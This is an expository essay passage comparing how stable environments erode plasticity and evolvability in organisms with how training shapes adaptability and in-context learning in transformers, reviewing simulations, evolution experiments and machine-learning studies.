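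Under both the reduction principle and the drift barrier, selection favors lower mutation rates, but the drift barrier explains why some mutation remains. On Lynch's account, it remains because selection cannot remove it, not because it could help the population adapt to future change. His account also applies in changing environments, since many mutations are harmful in any environment. A low mutation rate is therefore weak evidence that a stable environment selected against adaptability.

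### Plasticity with and without a cost

Individuals can also cope with change through phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop different traits in response to environmental cues. Some butterflies, for example, develop different wing patterns in the wet and dry seasons. The reduction principle applies to rates of imperfect inheritance, so it does not cover plasticity, which is a trait of the organism. Whether a stable environment selects against plasticity depends on how much the capacity for it reduces fitness.

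Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, distinguish the costs of plasticity from its limitations, a distinction associated with DeWitt, Sih and Wilson (1998). A cost lowers fitness even when the trait is exactly right, as when an organism has to maintain sensory machinery it isn't using. A limitation keeps the trait from being exactly right, for instance because plastic development is less precise.

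Scheiner and colleagues used the distinction to test biologist Conrad Waddington's idea of genetic assimilation, in which plasticity keeps a population alive after an abrupt change until genes with fixed effects produce the new trait and replace the plastic response. The simulated populations had at most 256 breeding adults, with ten genes that set the trait directly and ten that made it respond to the environment. The environment stayed constant for 1,000 generations, then the best trait value changed abruptly and the simulation ran for another 500.

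In the surviving populations, plasticity usually rose quickly during the first 25 generations. If it had no fitness penalty or limitation, it then levelled off and persisted, because a plastic individual with the right trait was as fit as a non-plastic one. If it had either, it declined slowly. By generation 500 it was near zero in most settings, though not after large jumps when plasticity was very effective or imprecision was low. Plasticity linked to imprecise development declined substantially within 200 generations only if the imprecision accounted for at least 40 per cent of the variation in the trait. Scheiner and colleagues doubt that most habitats stay stable long enough for assimilation to finish.

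In their view, Waddington's own experiments on fruit flies don't settle the matter because he compared traits at only two temperatures. A change at one temperature could reflect a shift in the trait at every temperature instead of a weaker response to temperature.

During the first 1,000 generations of the simulation, the environment gave the plasticity genes nothing to respond to. Without a fitness cost, these genes would have had no effect on fitness, and their values could have drifted without limit. Scheiner and colleagues therefore imposed a cost during this phase, even in the runs that were meant to have none. This bears on the neglect reading because it implies that, in a stable environment, selection neither removes nor repairs plasticity without a fitness cost.

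In real organisms, random mutations are more likely to break a complex response than to improve it. If mutations disable an unused response in one of every 100,000 births, half the lineages will have lost it after about 69,000 generations, even with no selection against it. Selection and the buildup of mutations can therefore both produce a population that no longer responds, and an observer needs to know how much keeping the response reduces fitness to tell them apart.

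Scheiner and colleagues cite a review that found little evidence that the capacity for plasticity reduces fitness in multicellular organisms, except under severe stress. Yet plasticity is less common than one might expect if it had no drawbacks. In a meta-analysis of plants, only 33 per cent of traits showed adaptive plasticity. Scheiner and colleagues suggest that selection may already have removed the kinds of plasticity that reduce fitness substantially, so biologists mostly measure kinds that have little effect on it.

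### How plasticity can evolve when every environment selects against it

Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated organisms that receive a cue C from the environment and develop a trait

P = a + bC

Biologists call the relation between the cue C and the trait value a reaction norm. The intercept a is the trait value when the cue is zero, and the slope b measures plasticity. There are ten environments, each with its own cue, and the best trait value is always 6 − 2C. A genotype with a = 6 and b = −2 therefore produces the best trait value in all ten. Fitness falls as the trait gets further from its best value, and there is also a fitness penalty of 0.1 times the absolute value of the slope.

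If the cue is 1, the best value is 4. The plastic genotype reaches it but incurs a penalty of 0.2 for its slope, while a rigid genotype with a = 4 and b = 0 reaches it with no penalty. The same is true in every other environment, so selection within any single environment eventually favours a rigid genotype. But if the cue then changes to 2 and the best value to 2, the plastic genotype's penalty is still only 0.2, while the rigid one misses the best value by 2.

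When each individual met all ten environments during its life, a population of 1,000 evolved the ideal reaction norm in under 3,000 generations. This is unsurprising, because plasticity then helps the individual directly. When the environment changed only every 4,000 generations or so, plasticity rose after each change and selection then removed it. The rigid genotype from the example shows why:

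- At the new cue of 2, a change in the slope moves the trait twice as far as an equal change in the intercept. Selection therefore acts more strongly on the slope, and the population reaches the new best value at roughly a = 3.6 and b = −0.8.
- The population is now partly plastic, in the right direction. Its error summed over the two environments has fallen from 2 to 1.2.
- The slope still costs 0.08, and most of the 4,000 generations remain. Selection gradually replaces slope with intercept until a = 2 and b = 0, and the summed error is 2 again.

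When the environment changed every generation, selection had no time to remove plasticity, and the population evolved the full plastic response even though each individual experienced only one environment. Plasticity had the higher long-term fitness in every setting that Rago and colleagues simulated, including the one where it failed to evolve, so selection produced a worse long-term result when it had time to work efficiently.

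The usual explanation for such results is lineage selection. If several lineages coexist through many environmental changes, the plastic ones do better on average and eventually replace the others. Rago and colleagues tested this by reducing the population to a single genotype. At each step the simulation generated one mutant, which replaced the current genotype only if it was fitter in the current environment. Lineages therefore could not compete across environments, but plasticity still evolved when the environment changed every generation and still failed to evolve when it changed every 40,000 generations.

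Rago and colleagues attribute both outcomes to the learning rate, their term for the amount of genetic change a population accumulates in each environment. When the rate is low, the population keeps part of its earlier slope and improves it in the next environment, whereas a high rate gives it time to remove the slope before the next change. They tested this by making mutations a hundred times smaller in the slow regime, where the environment changes every 4,000 generations. Plasticity then evolved, though it took much longer. It also evolved with a single genotype, changes every 40,000 generations and still smaller mutations.

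The learning rate affects the final outcome only when plasticity lowers fitness or has a similar drawback, such as unreliable cues. Without such a drawback, selection does not reduce the slope of a population that has reached the best trait value, and according to Rago and colleagues the population will eventually find the reaction norm that fits every environment. The simulation also favours plasticity because the rule connecting cue and best trait never changes, so a single straight line can stay correct forever. If the rule changed, a strong response to the old cue could be harmful.

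### Comparing evolution with gradient descent

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly updates the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Rago and colleagues' simulation resembles using gradient descent to fit a straight line to ten points, with a penalty on the line's slope. When organisms meet all ten environments in one lifetime, it is like computing each update from all ten points. When the environment changes every generation, it is like using one point per update. When it changes every 4,000 generations, it is like fitting one point almost perfectly before moving to the next.

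Ordinary training shuffles its data, so it resembles the two regimes in which plasticity evolved. A stationary distribution can contain widely varied examples and present them in rapid alternation, which makes it a poor match for a single stable environment. The biological argument would apply more directly to a network trained on very uniform data, or on one kind of data for a long time.

"Plasticity" also means different things in the two fields. In biology, it is an organism's ability to respond to a cue without genetic change, which corresponds to a network responding to its input with frozen weights. A network's plasticity corresponds to the population's ability to evolve new values of a and b. That ability never declined in Rago and colleagues' slow regime, where the population adapted again after every change. The regime resembles forgetting more than loss of plasticity, because the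 population loses its fit to earlier environments.

**Population.** A single training run has one set of weights, so its closest counterpart is the simulation with one genotype. That simulation's result can apply to training because it doesn't depend on competitors. The reduction principle describes a modifier spreading at the expense of rivals, so it can't apply in the same way to a single run, which has no rival network with a lower rate of change.

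**Heritable variation.** Weight changes persist from one update to the next, as mutations persist across generations. But the optimiser calculates the direction of each change instead of trying random mutations, and the randomness comes mainly from the choice of examples. More importantly, the developer usually sets the learning rate and the batch size, and the loss cannot change them. When the learning rate shrinks during training, it is following a preset schedule. Koop's agent is an exception because it adjusted its own step size, which rose from low starting values.

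An agent's exploration resembles mutation more closely, because the agent's weights determine how widely it spreads its actions. When exploring lowers reward, training can therefore reduce exploration, much as selection reduces a mutation rate.

In the biological models, selection removes plasticity only if plasticity reduces fitness or has a limitation. For a network, the equivalent of reduced fitness would be a higher training loss or a term added to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights. Even if a network with spare capacity can stay easy to retrain without increasing its loss, training might still erode that ability, as mutation erodes an unused response. Biological rates can't be used to predict how fast this would happen, because there is no way to convert generations into training updates.

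Some lineage selection occurs between training runs, but none occurs within a run. In meta-learning, an outer loop of training selects directly for adaptability by adjusting a network's starting weights or update rule according to how well it learns a series of new tasks. Developers also compare training recipes and keep the best. If they judge recipes only by the loss on data from the training distribution, they may favour one that leaves the network harder to retrain, even though no update within a run penalised adaptability. If they also fine-tune each candidate on new data, they can instead favour a recipe that leaves the network easier to retrain.

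Selection among recipes is probably imprecise, because a developer who compares a few dozen large runs cannot detect an advantage smaller than the random difference between two runs of the same recipe. This resembles Lynch's drift barrier, and small effects on adaptability, good or bad, could survive many rounds of selection.

### What carries over from biology

The safest inference is that neither selection nor gradient descent preserves an ability because it will be useful after a change that has not happened yet. But if the ability has no disadvantage under current conditions, neither process actively removes it. Anyone who claims that stable training penalises adaptability therefore has to identify a disadvantage, and the reduction principle does not provide one for an ordinary supervised network. The principle gives more support to the claim for agents that explore and for the choice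 between training recipes.

The learning-rate account also leads to a prediction that does not depend on competing lineages. Suppose two networks train on the same varied data in blocks, and a general solution performs slightly worse within each block than a specialised one. A network trained with long blocks and large updates should then specialise to each block in turn, while one trained with short blocks or small updates should learn to handle all the blocks. Experiments on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can test this by varying how long each training task stays the same.

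## What experiments with living populations found

Biologists can run something close to the fair test described in the first section by using organisms that breed quickly. They keep part of a population in constant conditions and part in changing ones for many generations, then compare how each responds to something new. The penalty and neglect readings apply as before. In the side-effect reading, a mutation here spreads because it is useful for something else and happens to damage the capacity to respond.

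### Algae in steady and fluctuating carbon dioxide

In *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, Schaum and Collins (2014) grew 16 lineages of the single-celled alga *Ostreococcus* for 400 generations. They grew each lineage under four carbon dioxide regimes. Two had a constant level, either 430 parts per million (roughly the present level) or 1,000 (a forecast for 2100). In the other two, the level changed every week, or about every five to eight generations, to a random value between 430 and 630 or between 700 and 1,300. They defined plasticity as how much a lineage changed its oxygen production when carbon dioxide rose.

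In the fluctuating regime near the present level, plasticity rose in 11 of the 16 lineages, stayed the same in two and fell in three. In the constant regime at the present level, it rose in four lineages and did not change significantly in the other 12. Schaum and Collins therefore found no measurable loss of plasticity after 400 generations of stable conditions.

Constant high carbon dioxide seems to have had a different effect, because plasticity fell in 10 of 16 lineages. But the algae from this regime stopped growing detectably for about two weeks when Schaum and Collins moved them back to the present level, and plasticity can't be measured in a culture that isn't growing. The fall may therefore be an artefact. Still, the halt in growth is itself a failure to cope with change, and the lineages from the fluctuating high regime did not stop growing. Those lineages had not recently met the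 present level either, since their carbon dioxide had never dropped below about 700. This difference between the two regimes is the experiment's best evidence that constant conditions narrowed what the algae could tolerate.

The fluctuating regime also seemed to carry a penalty, because at high carbon dioxide its lineages divided 14 to 18 per cent more slowly than those from the constant regime. But they competed better in mixed cultures and survived a sudden hour of heat more often. Schaum and Collins conclude that slow growth was an advantage, perhaps because it produced healthier daughter cells. If they are right, the experiment does not support the penalty reading. It was also too short to test neglect, if unused responses break as rarely as the previous section's calculation assumed.

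When carbon dioxide was high and fluctuating, a lineage's initial plasticity explained up to 47 per cent of the variation in how much its growth rate later evolved, but it was not a significant predictor when carbon dioxide was high and constant.

### Copepods that adapted to warm, acidified water

Copepods, small crustaceans near the base of the marine food web, lost plasticity much faster. In *Loss of transcriptional plasticity but sustained adaptive capacity*, Brennan, deMayo and colleagues (2022) kept four cultures of about 4,000 animals at 18 °C with present-day carbon dioxide levels. They kept four more at 22 °C with five times as much carbon dioxide, which makes the water more acidic. After 20 generations, or about a year, they moved some animals from each group into the other group's conditions for three generations.

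In the first generation after the move, the animals from present-day water changed the activity of 4,719 genes, and those from warm water changed only 372. The warm-water animals laid 48 per cent fewer eggs in present-day water than at home, while animals moved the other way laid as many as they had at home. When food was scarce, the warm-water lines laid 67 per cent fewer eggs than the present-day lines, and 70 per cent fewer of their young survived to adulthood. Their survival was already 60 per cent lower when food was plentiful, so much of that survival gap has little to do with food.

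Stability alone can't explain the loss, because the present-day lines lived in equally constant conditions for just as long and stayed plastic. The warm-water lines also had to adapt to a harsh environment. Brennan and colleagues think accumulated mutations are an unlikely cause, because 20 generations is too short a time. They suggest either that maintaining plasticity reduces fitness in warm, acidified water, so selection penalized it, or that gene variants which helped there were harmful in other conditions, which would make the loss a side effect. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and it had no group in fluctuating conditions.

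The warm-water lines partly recovered. By the third generation back in present-day water, their gene activity had come to resemble that of animals that had always lived there. Their gene frequencies also changed and they lost genetic diversity, so they seem to have recovered by evolving. Individuals had lost much of their ability to respond, but the population could still evolve. A comparable network would do badly on shifted data with its weights frozen but would still be easy to retrain.

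### Butterflies and flies from more and less variable places

Natural populations can show what happens over much longer periods. The butterfly *Bicyclus sanaos* lives in African rainforest, where plants stay green all year. Its ancestors probably left the seasonal savannah about 10 million years ago. For *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly* (2014), Oostra, Brakefield and colleagues raised its caterpillars at 19, 23 and 27 °C and compared the adults with those of a savannah relative, *Bicyclus anynana*. For *B. anynana*, cool conditions signal the coming dry season, and caterpillars that grow up in them become adults with smaller wing eyespots and a smaller share of body mass in the abdomen, where eggs develop.

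The rainforest species still had the eyespot response, at about the same strength, but its abdomen did not respond to temperature. This is surprising because a single hormonal system controls both responses in the savannah species.

A lack of selection does not explain well why the eyespots still respond to temperature. Even at one generation a year, there have been some 10 million generations in which mutations could have broken the response. Oostra and colleagues suggest that the response may still be slightly useful, since butterflies fly more on warm days and large eyespots may deflect attacks by predators. Alternatively, mutations that affect eyespot size may tend to change it at every temperature, which would leave the response intact. In the savannah species, breeders tried to weaken the response by artificial selection and failed.

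Oostra and colleagues think selection may have removed the abdomen's response, because an occasional cold spell would otherwise leave a female with fewer eggs for no benefit. The harm would then come from responding unnecessarily rather than from maintaining the ability to respond. The evidence covers only one species from each habitat, and only 20 per cent of the rainforest caterpillars survived at 19 °C, so the survivors may not have been typical.

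Manenti, Sørensen and Loeschcke (2017), in *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations*, found even less effect of stability. They collected three species of *Drosophila* fruit fly in Italy and Denmark. Daily temperatures varied more at the Italian site, so theory predicts more plasticity in the Italian flies. They raised offspring from each population at a constant 23 °C and under two regimes of daily fluctuation, then measured six traits, including development time, wing size and resistance to heat. Italian and Danish flies differed in plasticity in only two of the 18 comparisons.

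They also tested Danish flies whose ancestors had spent about 100 generations in the laboratory, mostly at constant temperatures. These flies were as plastic as freshly caught ones in five traits and less plastic in development time. In an earlier experiment on another fly species, the same group likewise found that constant and fluctuating temperatures changed the average values of traits but not their plasticity.

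The study may have missed a small effect of stability, but a large one is unlikely. All three differences occurred in development time and survival from egg to adult, which Manenti and colleagues measured on 360 eggs per population in each regime. The other four traits depended on only 16 to 20 females. The differences also went in the direction theory predicts, with less plasticity in the Danish and laboratory flies.

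### Bacteria that no longer need spores

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* responds to starvation by forming a spore, a dormant cell that survives heat and drought. In one experiment, five populations spent 6,000 generations in a rich medium containing glucose, which suppresses sporulation. The experimenters heated five other populations to 80 °C for ten minutes before each daily transfer, so that only spores survived. Sporulation declined in all five unheated populations, and two lost it completely.

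Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007), in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, used simulations and regression to investigate why the populations lost sporulation. Mutation alone was enough to explain the loss in four of the five populations, and they found evidence that selection had contributed in the fifth. This is the most direct support for the neglect reading among these experiments, although selection could also have contributed in the other four populations.

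Mutation alone is also a plausible explanation for the speed of the loss. For half the lineages to lose sporulation within 6,000 generations this way, a disabling mutation must occur in about one birth in 8,700. That rate is high, but sporulation depends on many genes, any of which a mutation can disable, and the mutation rate had risen in all ten populations. *Transcriptome Divergence and the Loss of Plasticity in Bacillus subtilis* (Maughan, Birky and Nicholson, 2008) found that small mutations, not large deletions, had caused the loss. This counts against the idea that the bacteria gained by discarding DNA they no longer used. Selection on other traits may still have sped up the loss. *Increased fitness and alteration of metabolic pathways during Bacillus subtilis evolution* reports that a new variant swept through four of the five populations between generations 1,000 and 2,000. Any sporulation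 defect in the founder of such a sweep would have spread with it.

Other cultures provide stronger evidence of a penalty. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, repeatedly moved bacteria to fresh medium and found that spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer out of 11. The replicates changed in parallel, in both behaviour and genes, which is more typical of selection than of random decay. *Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* reports that in a related species, nine of 38 mutations affected genes that regulate sporulation or the slowdown of growth before it, far more than chance would produce. Sporulation takes a lot of energy and cannot be reversed once it starts, so a mutant that delays it can use up the remaining food. Yet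 *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* describes a wild strain that kept its ability to form spores through long growth in rich medium.

These results are easier to reconcile if the penalty depends on how often the bacteria begin to sporulate. When glucose keeps the genes switched off, an intact sporulation system carries almost no penalty, and mutation determines whether it is lost. When the food runs out between transfers, a cell that forms a spore shortly before new food arrives falls behind its competitors. However, *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* still describes the relative importance of selection and neutral decay as unresolved.

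### Mutation rates in a constant environment

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has kept 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* under the same laboratory conditions for more than 50,000 generations. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that six of these populations became hypermutable. Mutations damaged their systems for preventing or repairing DNA errors, which raised their rate of point mutations about a hundredfold, whereas the reduction principle would predict a lower rate. Most of the hypermutable lineages later evolved lower rates by reversing the original mutation or compensating for it.

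Both changes are compatible with the theory, because the principle applies only near equilibrium. While large improvements are still available, a lineage with a high mutation rate finds them sooner, and its damaged repair gene spreads along with them. As the improvements get smaller, the harmful mutations matter more and selection favours a lower mutation rate. Selection in a constant environment can therefore favour the capacity to evolve while the population is still poorly adapted to it. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports a similar finding from a long-term experiment with *E. coli*, in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

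Lenski's populations also evolved without antibiotics and became more susceptible to them, which could be due to disuse or to side effects of beneficial mutations. If disuse were the main cause, the hypermutable populations, which have a hundred times the mutation rate of the others, should have lost more resistance. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility* compared the six hypermutable populations with the other six across 15 antibiotics and found no significant difference. It attributes the loss to side effects of beneficial mutations, which had built up to a similar extent in both groups. With only six populations in each group, the test could miss a moderate difference. Earlier work had found that hypermutable lineages were faster to lose a different ability, feeding on nutrients absent from their medium, as expected if disuse were the cause. The populations thus seem to have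 lost the two abilities for different reasons.

### Selecting bacteria for evolvability

In all these experiments, selection acted mainly on how well organisms did at the time. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, instead made survival depend on the ability to produce new variants. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with one form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its medium, and another that does not. The experiment worked as follows:

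- Each of four groups contained eight lineages. At every round, a lineage had to produce a mutant of the form it did not currently have, within six days in one direction and three in the other.
- A single colony of the new form founded the next round, so the lineage had to generate the opposite form afresh each time.
- If a lineage failed, it died out, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place.

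Two groups evolved mutation rates 300 to 350 times higher across the genome, and another died out at round 48. In the remaining group, successive mutations over many rounds increased the activity of one regulatory gene, which made copying errors there more common. A sequence of seven DNA letters in the gene then began to gain and lose extra copies. Adding a copy could switch the gene off, and removing it switched the gene back on. The mutation rate at this site eventually rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate in the rest of the genome did not change. The share of lineages that died out per round fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

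This result goes further than the reversal of the reduction principle under regular change, because mutation became more frequent where it helped, without the harm of a high rate everywhere. This did not require foresight, because each mutation gave the cell the form it needed in that round, and lineages differed in how easily their mutations allowed the next switch. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and think such strict conditions are probably rare in nature, except among pathogens that have to keep evading immune systems.

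The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve. The experiment does show that recurring change can build evolvability when whole lineages compete. But no group lived in a stable environment, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly populations would lose evolvability under stable conditions.

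### How far the results bear out the theory

The experiments are consistent with the theory that a stable environment does not necessarily remove an ability that barely reduces fitness. The algae and copepods kept at present-day carbon dioxide stayed plastic, and the laboratory flies mostly did too. But those populations spent only 20 to 400 generations in constant conditions, probably too few for disuse to have a visible effect. Disuse did have a large effect in the *Bacillus* populations, which had 6,000 generations and a raised mutation rate.

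Loss can be fast. The copepods lost much of their plasticity in 20 generations, and the repeatedly transferred *Bacillus* made fewer spores within four transfers. In both cases, selection on the ability itself or on something linked to it is a more likely cause than disuse. The evidence for disuse is good for sporulation under glucose and for the unused feeding abilities of *E. coli*, but weak for the copepods and for antibiotic resistance, so disuse is not clearly the most common cause of loss.

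The copepod experiment also suggests that how far a population has to adapt can matter more than whether its environment is constant. A network that starts from random weights must change a lot to fit its data, so early training is more like the move to warm water than life in the familiar tank. If the comparison holds, much of any damage to the network's ability to adapt could occur while the loss is still falling quickly, and further training on the same data after that might add little.

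## Experiments that vary how stable a transformer's training tasks are

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) controlled how quickly a transformer's training task changed. This came close to testing the learning-rate account's prediction about long and short blocks of training.

Ku and colleagues also started from biology, comparing in-context learning to phenotypic plasticity and in-weights learning to genetic change. If the comparison holds, a model should learn a stable task in its weights but keep relying on its prompt for a changing task, provided the prompt is reliable. They tested adaptation only with frozen weights and did not train the finished models on anything new, so the results don't show whether those models had become harder to retrain.

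### Two tasks with adjustable stability

In the first task, the model sees ten points from a wave, f(x) = A sin(x + φ), and predicts the wave's value at another input. The amplitude A and the phase φ change at every training step t according to

θ_t = αθ_{t−1} + (1 − α)θ̃_t

where θ is the pair (A, φ) and θ̃ is a fresh random draw. With α = 0 the model gets a new wave at every step, and with α = 1 it gets the same wave throughout. To make the prompt less reliable, Ku and colleagues added random noise to the ten points, with a variance between 0 and 1.5.

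The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of its 1,623 characters has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt contains two labelled images, one of which shows the same character as the query image. The model can therefore copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. At each training step a character keeps its label with probability γ, and stability is α = 2γ − 1. A label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, which ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

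The models were small four-layer transformers, each trained for 50,000 steps with 128 sequences per step. For each task, Ku and colleagues combined 11 values of α with 12 levels of reliability. They also added nine settings with different numbers of characters, for a total of 273 settings. They trained each setting with three random seeds, which produced 819 models.

To find out which source a model relied on, they gave it prompts that conflicted with its training. They drew a new task at random, built the prompt from it, and compared the model's prediction with two answers: the one that the prompt implied and the one that the current training task implied. If E_ICL is the error against the prompt's answer and E_IWL the error against the training answer, the preference score is

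S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

Suppose the prompt's wave has the value 0.8 at the query and the training wave has the value −0.4. A model that predicts 0.6 has a squared error of 0.04 against the prompt's wave and 1.00 against the training wave, so it scores 1.00/1.04, or 0.96. A prediction of −0.3 scores about 0.01. A prediction of 0.2 scores 0.5, although it matches neither wave. The score therefore measures which wave the model follows when the two differ, and a low score does not prove that the model is unable to learn from a prompt.

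### What the finished models relied on

At the end of training, both tasks showed the predicted pattern. Reliance on the prompt fell steeply as α approached 1, and the wave models then relied almost entirely on their weights. When tasks changed quickly and prompts were reliable, the models kept using the prompt. (One heading in the paper reads "Stable environments favor ICL", evidently by mistake, since the text below it and the plots show the opposite.)

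With Omniglot, stability made little difference until α was above about 0.95. Below that, the reliability of the prompt mattered most, perhaps because the weights had hardly any chance to learn a label before it flipped. By a rough calculation, a character at α = 0.95 keeps its label for 40 steps on average and appears as the query about three times in that period, if queries are spread evenly. At α = 0.999, a label lasts for 2,000 steps, or roughly 160 queries, but it still flips about 25 times before training ends.

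The wave results are harder to interpret because the update rule affects how varied the tasks are as well as how fast they change. Averaging each new draw with the old values pulls amplitude and phase towards the middle of their ranges. At α = 0.8, once the starting values have faded, amplitude and phase vary only a third as much as at α = 0. A model that always predicts the average wave then does fairly well and gets a low preference score, even though it has not followed any particular task. The conflict prompts still come from the full range of waves, so many of them are also unlike anything in the model's recent training. Omniglot is better evidence that stability itself matters, because every label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every α.

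It also provides the main exception. When the prompt's labels were always correct (ρ = 1), the Omniglot models kept a strong preference for the prompt even though the labels never changed. If stability alone suppressed in-context learning, that preference should have disappeared here too.

The loss probably explains this. Suppose labels never change but the prompt is right only 95 per cent of the time. A model that copies does best by giving the copied label a probability of 0.95, which leaves an average loss of about 0.20, whereas a model that has memorised every label can bring its loss to zero. If the prompt is always right, copying can also bring the loss to zero, so memorising has no advantage. On this reading, the penalty in the other stable runs came from the unreliable prompt, which corresponds in biology to a limitation of plasticity rather than a loss of fitness from maintaining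 it. Ku and colleagues likewise suggest that maintaining in-context learning may have almost no downside for a transformer, or that memorising the labels was too hard to learn.

### Which strategy the models learned first

In the Omniglot runs with very stable labels, models relied on the prompt early in training and on their weights later, a shift that Ku and colleagues compare to genetic assimilation. In the wave runs at α = 0.8, models instead relied on their weights first and began to use the prompt only later, especially when it was reliable.

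Ku and colleagues attribute the order to how hard each strategy is to learn. For Omniglot, using the prompt requires only simple matching, while using the weights requires memorising 1,623 labels. For the waves, storing one curve is easy, but working out an unknown curve from ten points requires a form of regression.

The researchers measured how hard each strategy was to learn by adding up a model's loss over the whole of training, since a strategy that is easy to learn lowers the loss early. To isolate in-context learning, they used perfect prompts and tasks that changed at every step. To isolate in-weights learning, they used useless or very noisy prompts and a task that never changed. In-context learning had the lower total loss for Omniglot, and in-weights learning had the lower total for the waves. In both cases, the model learned the easier strategy first.

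Two tasks are a weak basis for a general rule, so a further experiment changed the difficulty directly. With α = 0.999 and ρ = 0.95, it reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to as few as 100. Seeing every character at least once takes on the order of 12,000 random draws with the full set and about 460 with 100 characters. Models trained on the full set relied more on the prompt than on their weights throughout. Those trained on 100 characters initially relied on their weights, with a score below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt.

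This is good evidence that how hard each strategy is to learn determines which appears first. The later switch may have a different cause. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, and if it decayed to zero, as is usual, it was below 3 per cent of its peak for the last 5,000 steps. At α = 0.999, the labels are almost completely reshuffled over that many steps. Weights that barely change would then hold outdated labels, and the prompt would become the better source. Repeating the runs with a constant learning rate would show how much of the switch this explains.

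### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Earlier experiments had shown that training on a fixed distribution can produce in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot images followed by a query. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In some sequences, called bursty, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images. In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences increased. It also became stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies, so each character appeared less often.

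Most of these models learned in context or in their weights, but not both. They did both when a few characters were very common and many were rare, with frequencies following a power law similar to that of words in many languages. Recurrent networks of about the same size did not learn in context from the same data, so the architecture mattered as well.

Chan's team stopped after 500,000 training steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended most runs to 50 million steps, using only sequences in which the prompt contained the answer. In-context learning peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on this decline, but training on more characters or widening the network slowed it. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as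 the runs lasted.

This result conflicts with the exception Ku and colleagues found. In both experiments the labels never changed and the prompt was always right, but in-context learning faded in one and persisted in the other. Training length could explain the difference. Ku and colleagues trained each model on 6.4 million sequences. In a smaller version of the fading experiment, in-context learning and the strategy that replaced it coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million sequences. The learning rates and the number of labels also differed, so the sequence counts are not directly comparable. Still, the exception only rules out a penalty strong enough to act within 50,000 steps.

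In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on prompts containing two labelled images. At the end of training, the model still used the prompt, but it had lost the ability to learn a new pairing of image and label from it. Instead, it copied from the prompt the label it had learned to associate with the query, even when that label was beside the wrong image. If that label was missing from the prompt, the model's accuracy was barely above chance.

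The change inside the network was small. In-context learning of this kind needs a first layer that links each label to the image before it and a second layer that finds the matching image and copies its label. Later in training, the first layer stopped attending to the preceding item, while the second layer stayed much the same. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network barely changed their behavior. The experimenters argue that the two strategies compete for the first layer but share the second, and that the slow development of the final strategy helps in-context learning appear in the first place.

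It is less certain why in-context learning fades when both strategies can solve the task. In 2023, Singh's team suggested that a transformer matches images in the prompt only approximately, which leaves a small error that stored labels can remove. The 2025 experiment supports this explanation, because in-context learning persisted when the prompt contained exactly the same image as the query instead of another drawing of the same character. The effect of penalising large weights also fits, since the added penalty for memorising labels can outweigh the benefit of removing the error.

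### How many tasks the training data contain

An experimenter can also vary how many different tasks the data contain, rather than how long each task lasts. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew a fixed set of linear-regression tasks and gave the model a random one in each sequence. The model saw up to 16 examples in the prompt and had to predict the next value. The distribution of tasks never changed during a run.

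This problem has two ideal solutions that are easy to calculate. The memorising solution assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, and weights each task by how well it fits the examples. The general solution, ridge regression, assumes that any task is possible. Suppose there are only two training tasks, y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt contains four examples at x = 1, all with y = 2.2. With the experiment's noise variance of 0.25, the memorising solution predicts a slope of almost exactly 3, because the examples are about 600 times more likely under y = 3x than under y = x. Ridge regression predicts about 2.07, much closer to the slope of 2.2 that fits the examples best. The memorising solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so a model that learns the general solution to handle new tasks has a higher training loss.

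With few training tasks, the transformers approached the memorising solution, as expected given that penalty. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they approached ridge regression, and further training on the same tasks made them better at new ones. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while greater capacity raised it in small models. Long training on a stable distribution therefore narrowed or broadened what a model could do, depending on how many tasks the distribution contained.

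Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution is a stage on the way to memorising the training tasks. They analysed kernel regression, a simpler kind of learner with fixed features, on the same problem. As it gets more data, kernel regression first learns the average training task, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the individual training tasks. The general solution comes before memorising because it depends on simpler statistics of the training tasks. They also substantially delayed memorising in transformers, without changing the number of tasks, by removing the more complex statistics that distinguish the set of tasks from a normal distribution.

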